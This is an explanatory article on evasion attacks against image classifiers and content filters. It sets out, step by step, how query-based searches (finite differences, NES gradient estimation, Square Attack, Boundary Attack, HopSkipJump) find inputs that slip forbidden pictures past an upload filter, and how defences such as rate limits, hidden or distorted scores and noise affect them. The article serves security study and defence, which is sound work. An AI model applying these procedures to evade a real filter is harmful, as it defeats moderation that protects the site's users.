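# The query cost of finding misleading inputs, and how limiting access to a model reduces evasion risk

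## What are the two stages of an evasion attack?

In an evasion attack, someone crafts an input that makes a deployed machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The attacker changes only the input, whereas in a poisoning attack they tamper with the training data or the model's parameters beforehand. Common targets are systems that separate bad material from good, such as spam filters, malware detectors and the filters that social media companies run on uploaded pictures. The attacker usually has to search for an input that works before using it, which can take a great many trial inputs. Restricting access to the model is a defence because it makes that search slower and more expensive.

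The problem is older than modern neural networks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces it to work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to two 2004 papers on the linear classifiers in spam filters. In 2013, Szegedy's group and Biggio's group independently found an effective way to produce misleading inputs for neural networks as well. Szegedy's group gave these inputs their usual name, "adversarial examples".

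### The attacker's task

*Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) describes a typical case. A social media site passes every uploaded image through a model that screens for inappropriate content, and a user wants to post a picture that the site forbids. The model is a classifier, which assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. It receives the picture as a list x of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour value of each pixel. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 150,528 numbers. The classifier is a function f, and f(x) is the class it returns. The site blocks the picture when f(x) is one of the classes that count as bad.

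Whether the site blocks a picture depends only on f, not on what the picture shows, so the filter may block a harmless photograph of a puppy or let an obscene picture through. A misleading input (adversarial example) is an input that the model gets wrong because somebody built it for that purpose. On the site, it is a forbidden picture that the attacker has altered until the filter accepts it.

The alteration has to leave the content recognisable to people. Swapping the picture for a landscape could get the upload accepted, but the forbidden picture would not appear on the site. Researchers usually express this requirement as a perturbation bound, written ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make to the original input. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the size of the change is the largest change to any single number in the list. Under the ℓ2 norm, it is the straight-line distance between the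 original and altered lists, so many small changes add up. In one comparison of attacks, Debenedetti and colleagues set a target ℓ∞ distance of 8/255, which means that no colour value may move by more than eight steps on the 0 to 255 scale that image files commonly use.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, state the task formally for a targeted attack, which wants one particular wrong answer. With t for the wanted class and x′ for the altered input, it reads:

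Given x, t and ε, find an x′ such that ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) = t.

An untargeted attack accepts any wrong answer. If y is the correct class, the last condition becomes f(x′) ≠ y, which is easier to meet when there are hundreds of classes. For a filter with only two answers, "allowed" and "forbidden", targeted and untargeted attacks are the same, because there is only one wrong answer. If a filter has several bad classes, the attacker gains nothing by having a pornographic picture classified as a violent one, so x′ has to be assigned a class that isn't bad. Debenedetti and colleagues define success this way.

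Email needs another measure of change because words can't be altered by a percentage. *Input threats*, a chapter of the AI Exchange, the online AI security guide from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), gives an example. The sender of a phishing message adds a word that changes the filter's decision but not the message's meaning to its reader. Vassilev and colleagues note that altered text must keep the meaning of the original, and that attacks on malware detectors and network monitors face their own constraints, because a change that looks valid as a list of numbers may not correspond to any working program. In all these settings, ε serves to keep the changed input useful to the attacker.

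### Queries, access and feedback

A query is one input sent to the model together with the answer returned. For the user of the social media site, each attempted upload is a query. How much the attacker learns from a query depends on the attacker's access and on what the answer contains.

An attacker with black-box access sees only the model's inputs and outputs, while one with white-box access also has its parameters. Many real cases fall between the two, as when an attacker knows the network's architecture but not its parameter values. Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical, since they need only the interface that ordinary users have. An attacker with white-box access doesn't need to query the target, because he can run a copy of the model on his own machine and use its parameters to calculate which small changes to an input push the model toward a wrong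 answer.

Score feedback includes the model's confidence as a number, while label-only feedback gives just the chosen class. Ilyas and colleagues found both in commercial products. Clarifai's image detector returned the probability that a picture was "not safe for work", while Google Photos tagged users' pictures without giving any numbers. Google Cloud Vision gave confidence scores for some of the top classes and nothing for the rest.

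Suppose the attacker changes a few pixels and the probability of "forbidden" falls from 0.97 to 0.95. The picture is still blocked, but the attacker knows the change helped. With label-only feedback, both versions would come back as "forbidden" and the attacker would learn very little. An upload filter normally gives label-only feedback, since the picture either appears on the site or does not.

Label-only attacks therefore search near the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the model's answer changes from one class to another. Suppose an attacker gradually fades the forbidden image into an innocent landscape. At some point the filter's answer flips, and that point lies on the boundary. The image there is probably useless to the attacker, because most of the original picture has gone. The attacker needs a point on the boundary within ε of x. A single label shows only which side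 of the boundary a trial image is on, so finding such a point takes repeated trials, and different search algorithms use those trials differently.

### Searching and using

The search stage covers everything the attacker does to find x′. In a black-box attack on the upload filter, the attacker submits an altered picture, observes the answer and alters the picture again until a version within the bound gets through. This takes many queries. OWASP estimates that an attacker without knowledge of the model typically needs thousands, while Vassilev and colleagues report that recent techniques usually need under 1,000. The two estimates are not strictly comparable, because the number depends on the algorithm, the feedback, the size of ε and whether the attack is targeted.

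Some services also charge for queries. Ilyas and colleagues reported in 2018 that Clarifai's detector was free for the first 2,500 predictions and then cost at least $2.40 per thousand. At that minimum rate, a search of a million queries would have cost about $2,400.

In the use stage, the attacker submits the finished input where the error matters, and one submission may be enough. It leaves little trace, because the filter accepts the picture and the site records it like any other accepted upload. A cap low enough to prevent a single submission would also shut out ordinary users, so query limits work almost entirely by hindering the search.

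The two stages sometimes coincide. If the attacker searches on the live site, the last query of the search is also the use, because the first altered picture to get through is already posted. In other cases, the use comes later. An attacker may work out on a computer which stickers will make a road-sign classifier fail, then put them on a sign, or may test an email against a filter in his own account and send it to the real recipients a week later.

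An attacker can reuse a misleading picture that has passed a filter once, posting it from other accounts for as long as the model stays the same. Vassilev and colleagues describe work by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues on universal perturbations, which are small patterns that cause errors when added to most images. An attacker with such a pattern would not need a new search for each picture. If the search took 10,000 queries and the attacker used the pattern on 1,000 pictures, the average would be ten queries per picture. However, Vassilev and colleagues list these perturbations among the white-box attacks, so they are better evidence that reuse is possible than that an outsider with only query access can achieve it with few queries. Their taxonomy also mentions a universal attack that researchers demonstrated against a commercial malware detector from Cylance.

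Some attackers hardly search at all. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of a commercial detector of phishing web pages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers identified 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made with simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring images. None of the 100 seemed to come from an optimising search. The sample is biased, because a well-optimised attack would aim to make the detector confidently accept the page, and such a page would not have been marked as uncertain. But the study shows that real attackers sometimes try something crude and see whether it works, which a limit on queries does little to prevent.

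### The argument for limiting access

According to the introduction to OWASP's list of controls against evasion, an attack typically has two stages. The attacker first searches for inputs that mislead the model, then uses them. The search "can be very intensive" because it involves trying many variations, so limiting access to the model, for example with a rate limit (a cap on queries per unit of time), mitigates the risk. OWASP adds that the attacker may instead search on a similar or identical model and use the resulting inputs against the target, which is known as a transfer attack.

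The same reasoning supports several other controls on OWASP's list. Requiring users to identify themselves reduces the number of people who can start a search. Hiding confidence scores makes each query less informative, and monitoring may reveal a long run of similar inputs. All of these measures depend on the search passing through an interface that the defender controls. OWASP therefore drops rate limits, hidden scores and the detection of suspicious input series from its recommendations against transfer attacks, and recommends protecting the model from theft instead. It also drops them for attackers who have poisoned the training data to plant a hidden trigger in the model, because these attackers already know which input will work.

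This is practical guidance, which OWASP supports with rough estimates of query counts rather than experiments. The word "typically" also matters, given the phishing pages above. Still, the description of the attack agrees with how security specialists elsewhere divide the subject.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems from an American non-profit research organisation, groups attackers' methods by purpose. One group, "AI Attack Staging", covers preparations such as crafting adversarial data and training a stand-in for the target model. Another, "Impact", covers harm to the target system, such as manipulating it or eroding confidence in it. The staging group is broader than the search stage of an evasion attack because it also includes poisoning. For evasion, though, MITRE makes much the same division between stages. Crafting the data counts as preparation, and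 "Evade AI Model" is something the attacker does with the result. Evasion may also be a step towards another aim, as when an attacker evades a malware detector to carry out a conventional break-in.

MITRE also describes a step in which the attacker checks that the input works. This check may be hard to detect because it can take very few queries, or none if the attacker has an offline copy of the model. Once it succeeds, the attacker can choose when to use the input, and may use it against many devices, such as cameras or phones, that run copies of the same model without checking it again on each one.

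According to MITRE, an attacker can use a model's query interface both to craft and check an input and to deliver it later. A black-box search needs more queries than a white-box one and may run through an interface that the defender monitors, which would expose the preparation. An attacker who has obtained the whole model can craft and check inputs offline, so the defender may see nothing until the finished input arrives.

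## Why does the search take so many queries?

A black-box attacker has to work out from the model's answers how to change an input, and learns little from each one. When the answers include scores, attackers commonly either estimate the best direction in which to change the input or try random changes and keep the ones that help, as *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) describes. Both approaches take many queries, mainly because an image consists of so many numbers.

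### What a white-box attacker calculates

A model's score for a class depends on every number in the input. The slope for one number is the rate at which the score rises as that number increases. The gradient is the list of all the slopes, and it gives the direction of change in the input that raises the score fastest.

A white-box attacker who wants the model to assign a picture to class t first computes the gradient of the score for t. He does this by backpropagation, which works backwards through the network's layers and gives the whole gradient in a single pass. He then changes the picture slightly in the direction of the gradient, computes the gradient again, and repeats until the model assigns the picture to t. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) note in *Prior Convictions* that a few such steps are often enough.

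Backpropagation requires the model's parameters. An attacker without them can still measure a slope by changing a number in the input and seeing how far the score moves.

### A toy example with four features

Suppose a filter takes four numbers between 0 and 1 and computes a score for "allowed":

s(x) = 0.5 + 0.3x₁ − 0.2x₂ + 0.1x₃ − 0.4x₄

The filter accepts an input if its score is above 0.5. The attacker starts with (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which scores 0.40, so the filter blocks it. He sees the score but doesn't know the formula. To find the first slope, he submits the input with the first feature raised by 0.1 and gets 0.43, then submits it with that feature lowered by 0.1 and gets 0.37. The two scores differ by 0.06 over a distance of 0.2, so the slope is 0.3. He does the same for the other three features.

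| Feature | Score when raised by 0.1 | Score when lowered by 0.1 | Difference ÷ 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.3 |
| x₂ | 0.38 | 0.42 | −0.2 |
| x₃ | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.1 |
| x₄ | 0.36 | 0.44 | −0.4 |

After eight queries, he knows all four slopes. If the perturbation bound ε is 0.15 under the ℓ∞ norm, he raises the score most by adding 0.15 to the features with positive slopes and subtracting 0.15 from the others. The new input, (0.65, 0.35, 0.65, 0.35), scores 0.55, and the filter accepts it.

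This is the method of finite differences. If eᵢ is a list with a 1 in position i and zeros everywhere else, and h is the size of the trial change, then:

slope i ≈ [s(x + heᵢ) − s(x − heᵢ)] / 2h

The formula is exact for the toy filter because the filter's score is linear. A neural network's score curves as the input changes, so the formula is only approximate and h has to be small. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) used the formula with h = 0.0001 to attack image classifiers.

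### From four features to a photograph

Chen and colleagues' largest target was Inception v3, a network that sorts photographs into the classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. It takes colour images of 299 by 299 pixels. At two queries per colour value, one full estimate of the gradient takes:

2 × 299 × 299 × 3 = 536,406 queries

An attacker can almost halve the number of queries by querying the unchanged picture once and then only raising each value, instead of both raising and lowering it. This brings the total to 268,204, but the estimated slopes are less accurate where the score curves. Smaller pictures need fewer queries, but a 64 by 64 colour image still needs 24,576 at two per value.

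The toy attacker needed only one estimate because a linear function has the same slopes everywhere. In a neural network the slopes change as the picture changes, so the attacker needs a new estimate after each step. Chen and colleagues note that a targeted attack sometimes takes hundreds of steps, and a hundred full estimates would take more than 53 million queries. They also say that one evaluation of the network takes tens of milliseconds on a single graphics processor. At ten milliseconds per query, a single estimate would take about an hour and a half.

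Their attack therefore estimates only part of the gradient at a time. It picks a colour value at random, measures its slope with two queries and changes that value immediately. In practice, they process 128 values at a time. They also reduce the number of values to search over by designing the alteration as a small image, for example 32 by 32 pixels, and stretching it to cover the full picture. They later switch to a finer grid and concentrate on the regions where earlier changes have been largest, which tend to lie near the main object. Even so, Ilyas and colleagues estimate that a targeted attack on an ImageNet classifier with the methods of the time took on the order of millions of queries.

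### Estimating the gradient from random directions

In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues reduced the cost by changing all the colour values at once. Their estimator is a form of natural evolution strategies (NES), an older technique for optimising a function without computing its gradient. To push a picture x towards the wanted class t, the attacker repeats the following round:

1. Draw 25 random directions, u₁ to u₂₅. Each is a list of 268,203 random numbers from a bell curve centred on zero, one for each colour value.
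2. For each direction u, query the two pictures x + σu and x − σu, and record the score for t. The number σ sets the size of the trial change, and Ilyas and colleagues used 0.001. The 25 pairs take 50 queries.
3. Multiply each direction by the difference between its two scores, and average the results. A direction in which the score rose a lot gets a large weight, and one in which it fell gets a negative weight.
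4. Move every colour value up or down by a fixed step η, here 0.01, according to the sign of the average for that value.
5. Compare the result with the original picture. If any value has moved further than ε, bring it back to the limit. This is called projection.

With m for the number of directions and P(t | x) for the score that the model gives class t on picture x, the weighted average in step 3 is:

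ĝ = (1 / 2mσ) × Σₖ [P(t | x + σuₖ) − P(t | x − σuₖ)] uₖ

The new picture is Π(x + η · sign(ĝ)), where Π is the projection. The attacker stops when the model assigns the picture to t.

In the toy filter, a single pair of queries gives a rough estimate of the gradient. Let u be (1, 1, −1, 1), using whole numbers for simplicity, and let σ be 0.1. The two trial inputs score 0.36 and 0.44. The difference is −0.08, and dividing by 2σ gives −0.4. The estimated gradient is −0.4 times u, or (−0.4, −0.4, 0.4, −0.4), while the true one is (0.3, −0.2, 0.1, −0.4). The sizes are inaccurate, but three of the four signs are right. A step of 0.15 in the estimated direction raises the score from 0.40 to 0.46, which is 40 per cent of the possible gain for a quarter of the queries.

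Averaging over many directions brings the estimate closer to the truth. Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, explain why in their analysis of a closely related estimator. If w₁, w₂ and so on are the true slopes, one direction gives this estimate of slope i:

wᵢuᵢ² + (the sum of wⱼuⱼuᵢ over all the other features j)

The average of uᵢ² is 1, so the first term averages to the true slope. The other terms average to zero because the entries of u are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. But in any single estimate, those terms add noise from all the other features, and a photograph has 268,202 of them.

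Querying in mirrored pairs removes another source of noise. The two pictures in a pair have nearly the same score, so subtracting one score from the other cancels the part they share and leaves the effect of moving along u.

### Why a noisy estimate is enough

The attack uses only the signs of the estimated slopes, so errors in their size do not matter unless they flip a sign. The attack can also succeed when many of the signs are wrong. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry ran an untargeted test of this on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. They set a randomly chosen 20 per cent of the signs to their true values and picked the rest at random, so about 60 per cent were right overall. After a single step of 0.05 in the direction given by those signs, the network misclassified more than 60 per cent of the pictures.

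An estimate from 25 directions is much worse than that. It gets about 50.4 per cent of the signs right, by a rough calculation that treats all the slopes as equally steep. Across 268,203 values, that is about 2,000 more right signs than wrong ones, so each step tends to raise the score only slightly, and the attacker takes many steps to make up for it. Ilyas and colleagues also add momentum, which carries part of the earlier estimates into the next step. This helps because the errors in different rounds are largely independent and partly cancel, while the true slopes change only gradually. In *Prior Convictions*, the gradients at successive steps typically had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means the same direction.

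### The result in 2018

Ilyas and colleagues tested the estimator on Inception v3 with 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet pictures. They picked a target class at random for each picture, set ε to 0.05 and allowed up to a million queries. The attack succeeded on 99.2 per cent of the pictures, with a median of 11,550 queries.

The median search used 11,550 queries, enough for 231 estimates of 50 queries each, with one estimate per step. (The paper's pseudocode uses 50 pairs of queries per estimate instead of 25, which would mean about 115 estimates of 100 queries each.) Computing a single full gradient by finite differences would have taken about 46 times as many queries as the median search. At Clarifai's minimum rate, the full gradient would have cost nearly $1,300 and the median search about $28.

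Ilyas and colleagues describe their method as two to three orders of magnitude more efficient than earlier gradient estimation. They didn't directly compare it with the attack by Chen and colleagues, who measured the size of the change to the input by the ℓ2 norm and ran their attack for a fixed number of steps. The figure is best treated as rough. Later attacks need far fewer queries.

### Random search

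An attacker can also search without using slopes. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses random search, a method from the 1960s. Each trial changes part of the picture at random, and the attacker keeps the change if it helps.

In an untargeted attack, a change helps if it reduces the margin, which is the score for the correct class minus the highest score for any other class. The attacker first divides the picture into vertical stripes one pixel wide and randomly shifts each of the three colour channels in each stripe up or down by ε. He then picks a square at a random position and, for each channel, sets the whole square to either ε above or ε below the original picture. He uses one query to get the new margin. If it is smaller than before, he keeps the square, and otherwise he restores what was there. He keeps trying squares until the margin falls below zero,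 which means another class has the highest score.

The first squares each cover 5 per cent of the picture, so they are about 67 pixels on a side for Inception v3. They shrink on a fixed schedule, so the early trials make coarse changes and the later ones refine them.

Each trial uses one query, and the attack spends none on small exploratory steps because it keeps nearly every colour value at the edge of the permitted range from the start. Earlier work had found that successful ℓ∞ alterations usually lie there. Changing pixels in squares also reduces the number of queries. Many image classifiers are convolutional networks, whose filters scan the picture in small square patches, and a compact square completely fills more of these patches than any other shape with the same number of pixels. On ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, the attack needed 73 queries on average with squares and 339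 when Andriushchenko and colleagues scattered the changed pixels at random.

Random search also works on some models that defeat gradient estimation. Some defences make a model's slopes close to zero or misleading around ordinary inputs, which is called gradient masking. An attacker who follows the slopes then makes little progress, even with white-box access. Andriushchenko and colleagues tried several attacks on a classifier of handwritten digits that has this property, with an ℓ2 bound of 2.5. A white-box gradient attack with 100 restarts left 36.0 per cent of the images correctly classified, while Square Attack, a random search, left 2.4 per cent with at most 10,000 queries per image. Hiding the slopes therefore doesn't necessarily increase the number of queries an attacker needs.

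NES and Square Attack remain in use. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) adapts both, along with four other score-based attacks.

### What drives the count

Researchers usually give each attack a query budget, the maximum number of queries it may make for one input. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) defines an attack as failed if it uses up this budget without finding a misleading input. The budget an attacker needs depends mainly on the number of input values, the attacker's goal, the size of ε and the noise in the model's answers.

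Duchi and colleagues gave a mathematical basis for the effect of input size by studying convex problems, in which any local minimum is also the lowest point overall. For an input of d numbers, they showed that after k steps, each using a pair of function values, the remaining error is at most proportional to √(d/k). With the true gradient, the bound would be proportional to √(1/k). The number of steps an attacker needs to reach a given accuracy without the gradient therefore grows in proportion to d. They also proved that no method restricted to function values can do much better in the worst case. The score surface of a neural network isn't convex, so the result is a guide but isn't guaranteed to hold there.

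Photographs take fewer queries than the worst case because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar slopes. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry therefore estimated one slope per colour for each tile of 6 by 6 pixels, which reduces the 268,203 unknown slopes to about 7,500. They added the tiles to their earlier attack, which reuses the estimate from one step in the next. On the pictures where NES also succeeded, this cut the attack's average from 1,214 queries to 703. A defender therefore can't rely on the number of pixels to keep the number of queries high.

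The attacker's goal can affect the number of queries even more. Against Inception v3 with ε at 0.05, Square Attack needed a mean of 197 queries and a median of 24 to produce any wrong answer. For a randomly chosen target class, the mean was 4,584 and the median 2,859. An untargeted attacker can settle for whichever wrong class is closest, while an attacker with a random target usually has to raise a very low score above all the others. The two goals are the same for a filter with only two answers, so the high counts for targeted attacks on ImageNet may overstate how many queries it takes to get past such a filter.

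A larger ε makes the search easier because a poor estimate can still be good enough. With ε at 0.15, the toy attacker who used one pair of queries reached a score of 0.46. With ε at 0.3, the same two queries would raise the score to 0.52, and the filter would accept the input. With ε below 0.1, no number of queries would help, because even the best change leaves the score under 0.5. Andriushchenko and colleagues found the same pattern on Inception v3. When they reduced ε from 0.05 to 4/255, or about 0.016, the mean for an untargeted attack rose from 197 to 1,013 queries and the median from 24 to 391. The failure rate rose from 0.3 to 5.4 per cent. The means and medians cover only successful attacks, so they understate how much harder the task became.

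Noise in the answers increases the number of queries needed because the attacker relies on small differences between scores. Suppose the toy filter rounds its scores to two decimal places and the attacker uses trial changes of 0.01. The true scores for the first feature are 0.403 and 0.397, but he receives 0.40 both times and concludes that the slope is zero. Larger trial changes would solve this problem, but on a curved function they give a less accurate slope. Rounding the input has a similar effect. The σ of 0.001 that Ilyas and colleagues used is about a quarter of one step on the 0 to 255 scale. If an attacker had to upload ordinary image files, rounding to whole steps would erase about 95 per cent of the changes in each trial picture.

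When the noise is random, the attacker can repeat a query and average the answers, but halving the error takes four times as many queries. Some defences deliberately add randomness to the scores. *Random Logit Scaling* proposes multiplying the model's raw outputs by a random factor, which leaves the top class unchanged but distorts the differences that the attacker measures. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) proposes another defence aimed at the gradient estimate. Noise can also disrupt random search, since a misleading score can make the attacker keep a change that hurts the attack or discard one that helps it.

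## How much does hiding the model's scores help?

An attacker who estimates slopes or compares margins relies on the model's scores, so a defender can make the search harder by returning less detailed scores or none. OWASP calls this obscuring confidence. A service can round its scores, replace them with coarse ranges, add noise to them or leave them out. Some services can't leave them out. For example, a doctor using a diagnostic model may need to see its confidence score. In such cases, OWASP recommends giving the least detail the task allows.

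In a 2018 test by Ilyas and colleagues, hiding the model's scores multiplied the number of queries an attack needed by more than 200. Later attacks need fewer queries when they see only labels, so hiding the scores now protects less than that figure suggests.

### Rounded and noisy scores

Rounding hides small changes in the score, but the attacker can still find where the rounded value jumps. In the toy filter with four features, the attacker's first input, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), has a true score of 0.40. If the filter rounds to two decimal places, it returns 0.40 for any true score between 0.395 and 0.405. The attacker can raise x₁ until the returned score changes to 0.41, at about x₁ = 0.517, and lower it until the score changes to 0.39, at about x₁ = 0.483. The true score rises by 0.01 between these points, which are 0.033 apart, so the slope is 0.3. Finding each jump by repeated halving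 takes about seven queries, while exact scores would reveal the slope in two queries total.

Wider score ranges put the jumps further apart, which makes the attacker's estimate of the slope less accurate on a curved function. With only two ranges, the attacker learns no more from a score than from a label. OWASP reports no measurements of how well any of these defenses work and advises services to test them on their own models.

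Random noise makes the attacker repeat queries, but it can also reduce accuracy for ordinary users. *Dashed Line Defense* tests a defence that adds noise to each picture before the model classifies it. At the stronger of two settings, the ImageNet classifier WideResNet-50 got 53.3 per cent of pictures right under attack, compared with 1.6 per cent without a defence. However, the noise also made it misclassify 4.2 per cent of the unaltered pictures that it had classified correctly without noise.

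### Showing only the top class

Some services return scores for only the few most likely classes. Ilyas and colleagues tested the strictest version, in which the attacker sees only the top class and its score. A targeted attacker who starts from the original picture then can't measure his progress, because the service doesn't return the score of the class he wants.

The attacker can get around this by starting from a picture that the model already assigns to the target class t, so that the score for t is visible from the beginning. He moves the picture towards the original x for as long as t remains the top class, then uses the gradient estimator to raise the score for t so that he can move the picture closer again. In the experiments, the permitted distance from x began at 0.5 and shrank to 0.05. At the published rate of 0.001 per round, that takes 450 rounds. With 50 queries per gradient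 estimate, the search would need 22,500 queries even if every move worked at the first attempt.

Ilyas and colleagues also used this method on Google Cloud Vision, which returned at most ten labels, with scores that did not behave like probabilities. They started from a photograph of a dog and ended with a picture that looked like a group of skiers but that the service labelled "dog" with a score of 91 per cent. The perturbation bound was 0.1, twice that in their other tests.

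### Replacing a score with fifty labels

An attacker who sees only labels can still estimate how close a picture is to the decision boundary. Ilyas and colleagues did this by making 50 copies of the picture, shifting every colour value in each copy by a random amount of up to 0.001, and querying them all. If the model assigns 40 of the 50 copies to t, the attacker uses 0.8 in place of the missing score. This share changes as the attacker alters a picture near the boundary, but far from the boundary all the copies get the same label and the attacker learns nothing.

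They then used this substitute score in the attack they had built for top-class scores. The table compares all three attacks on Inception v3, with the same ε and random targets as before. The last column shows what the queries would cost at Clarifai's minimum price.

| What the attacker sees | Pictures | Success rate | Median queries | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scores | 1,000 | 99.2% | 11,550 | $28 |
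| Top class and its score | 1,000 | 93.6% | 49,624 | $119 |
| Top class only | 100 | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,480 |

Removing the last score increased the median number of queries about 54 times, from 49,624 to 2.7 million. Most of that increase comes from the method, since replacing each score with 50 labels would alone bring the total to about 2.5 million. The 2.7 million figure therefore applies to this particular substitute, and it was measured on only 100 pictures. The substitute is also imprecise, because a sample of 50 copies has a typical error of about seven percentage points when the true share is one half.

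OWASP's main criticism of hiding confidence is that attackers can approximate it by submitting similar inputs and seeing whether the answer changes, as this attack does. OWASP compares hiding confidence to gradient masking and calls it fragile if used alone. The attack can still be harder in practice. For example, on a site that accepts only ordinary image files, rounding would make the 50 copies identical, so the attacker would have to use larger shifts.

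### Searching along the decision boundary

An attacker who sees only the model's labels can find a misleading input without reconstructing the scores. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which starts from a picture the model already gets wrong. For an untargeted attack, this can be random noise. At each step, the attacker moves the picture in a random direction while keeping its distance from the correctly classified original, then moves it slightly closer to the original. If the model still gets the picture wrong, the attacker keeps the change, and otherwise he discards it. The picture gradually moves along the model's decision boundary towards the original.

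The final pictures were about as close to the originals as those from white-box attacks. On Inception v3, the median squared change was 14 per cent smaller than with Carlini and Wagner's attack, a standard white-box method, and 25 per cent larger than with DeepFool, another white-box method. So hiding the scores did not force an attacker who could complete the search to make more visible changes. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of the field, reports that the search can take up to hundreds of thousands of updates to produce a good result.

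Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, identified one source of the waste. The Boundary Attack discards every trial that crosses back over the boundary, although such a trial helps to show which way the boundary faces. Their attack, HopSkipJump, uses both kinds of answer. It starts with a picture that already has the wrong label the attacker wants and proceeds as follows:

1. Query the picture halfway between this one and the original. Keep the half of the path on which the answer changes, and repeat until the remaining stretch is very short. This binary search ends at a picture z on the boundary.
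2. Make B small random changes to z and query each result. Score a change +1 if the picture still has the wrong label and −1 if it doesn't. Multiply each direction by its score and average them.
3. Move z in the averaged direction, shortening the step if necessary so that the picture keeps the wrong label.
4. Return to the boundary with another binary search towards the original, and start again from step 2.

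With φ for the score of +1 or −1, u₁ to u_B for the random directions and δ for the size of the trial change, the estimate in step 2 is:

(1 / B) × Σ_b φ(z + δu_b) u_b

Suppose the toy filter returns only "allowed" or "blocked", and ε is 0.15 under the ℓ∞ norm. The attacker knows that the filter allows (1, 1, 1, 0). A binary search between this input and the original (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) takes him to about (0.667, 0.667, 0.667, 0.333), which is on the boundary. It is 0.167 from the original, just outside the bound. He then tries three small changes:

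| Direction | Answer | Direction × score |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | allowed | (1, −1, 1, −1) |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | blocked | (−1, −1, −1, −1) |
| (1, −1, 1, 1) | allowed | (1, −1, 1, 1) |

The average is (0.33, −1, 0.33, −0.33). By luck, all four signs are right. He moves each feature by 0.1 according to its sign and reaches (0.767, 0.567, 0.767, 0.233), which the filter allows. He then caps how far each feature can be from its original value and searches for the smallest cap at which the filter still allows the input. The cap is about 0.142, which is within the bound and gives an input of about (0.642, 0.567, 0.642, 0.358). If each binary search takes ten queries, the whole search takes 24, compared with nine when he had exact scores.

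Labels are most informative at the boundary, where small random changes produce each label about half the time. Further away, nearly every change produces the same label. If the boundary is almost flat around z, a rough calculation shows that an attacker who sees only labels needs about 1.6 times as many random directions as one who sees exact changes in the score. The substitute score of 2018 used 50 labels for every score. HopSkipJump needs further queries because it runs a binary search in every round and starts a long way from the original. The trial changes also have to be very small for large pictures. In the analysis by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, δ shrinks in proportion as the number of input values grows.

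HopSkipJump's developers report that it needs significantly fewer queries than several earlier label-only attacks, and describe it as more efficient than the 2018 attack by Ilyas and colleagues. Such methods start with a misleading picture and gradually bring it closer to the original. This makes a single query count hard to give, so researchers usually compare the remaining distance after a given number of queries. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, notes that HopSkipJump achieves smaller median changes and a higher success rate than the Boundary Attack. HopSkipJump also did better against defended classifiers of handwritten digits when both attacks had the same number of queries.

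A defender can add randomness to the labels as well as the scores. Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause note in *PopSkipJump* that many attacks rely on the model always giving the same answer to the same input, and often fail when it doesn't. They adapted HopSkipJump to classifiers whose answers vary randomly, so a defender can't count on randomness to stop an attacker who expects it.

### Returning misleading scores

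A service that has to show scores can distort them while keeping the predicted label. *Dashed Line Defense*, from February 2026, distorts the margin between the top two classes, which random search tries to reduce. An earlier defence, Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), makes the reported margin rise when the true one falls, within each interval of the scale. An attacker who knows this can keep the input changes that raise the reported margin.

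To prevent this, Dashed Line Defense divides the scale into intervals and each interval into narrow strips. In every other strip, the reported margin rises with the true margin. In the others, it falls as the true margin rises. With the published settings, each interval is 6 units long on the model's raw score scale, and the defense reports a true margin of 5.85 as about 5.9 but a true margin of 5.9 as about 0.03. An attacker who sees the second value thinks he has almost succeeded. As he lowers the true margin, the reported margin either rises slowly or jumps back up, so he rejects the changes that help him.

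The experiments used 1,000 ImageNet pictures that the model had classified correctly. The attacker ran Square Attack with ε = 0.05 and 2,500 queries per picture, and tried four rules for deciding which changes to keep. The table gives the percentage of pictures that WideResNet-50 still classified correctly. It includes results for the original AAA and a later version based on a sine wave.

| Changes the attacker keeps | No defence | Original AAA | Sine AAA | Dashed Line Defense |
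|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those that lower the margin | 1.6 | 73.4 | 52.4 | 72.3 |
| Those that lower it, then those that raise it, switching when stuck | 5.9 | 22.2 | 36.8 | 71.9 |
| Those that lower it, and some others at a fixed rate | 36.4 | 70.8 | 55.8 | 64.8 |
| Those that lower it, and some others at a falling rate | 58.1 | 61.9 | 55.9 | 60.9 |

Switching direction defeats the original AAA on most pictures but has almost no effect on Dashed Line Defense. The new defence does worst against the rule that accepts unhelpful changes less and less often, which leaves 60.9 per cent of pictures correctly classified. But this rule is a poor attack even without a defence, leaving 58.1 per cent correctly classified, so the result is weak evidence about what a more capable attacker could do.

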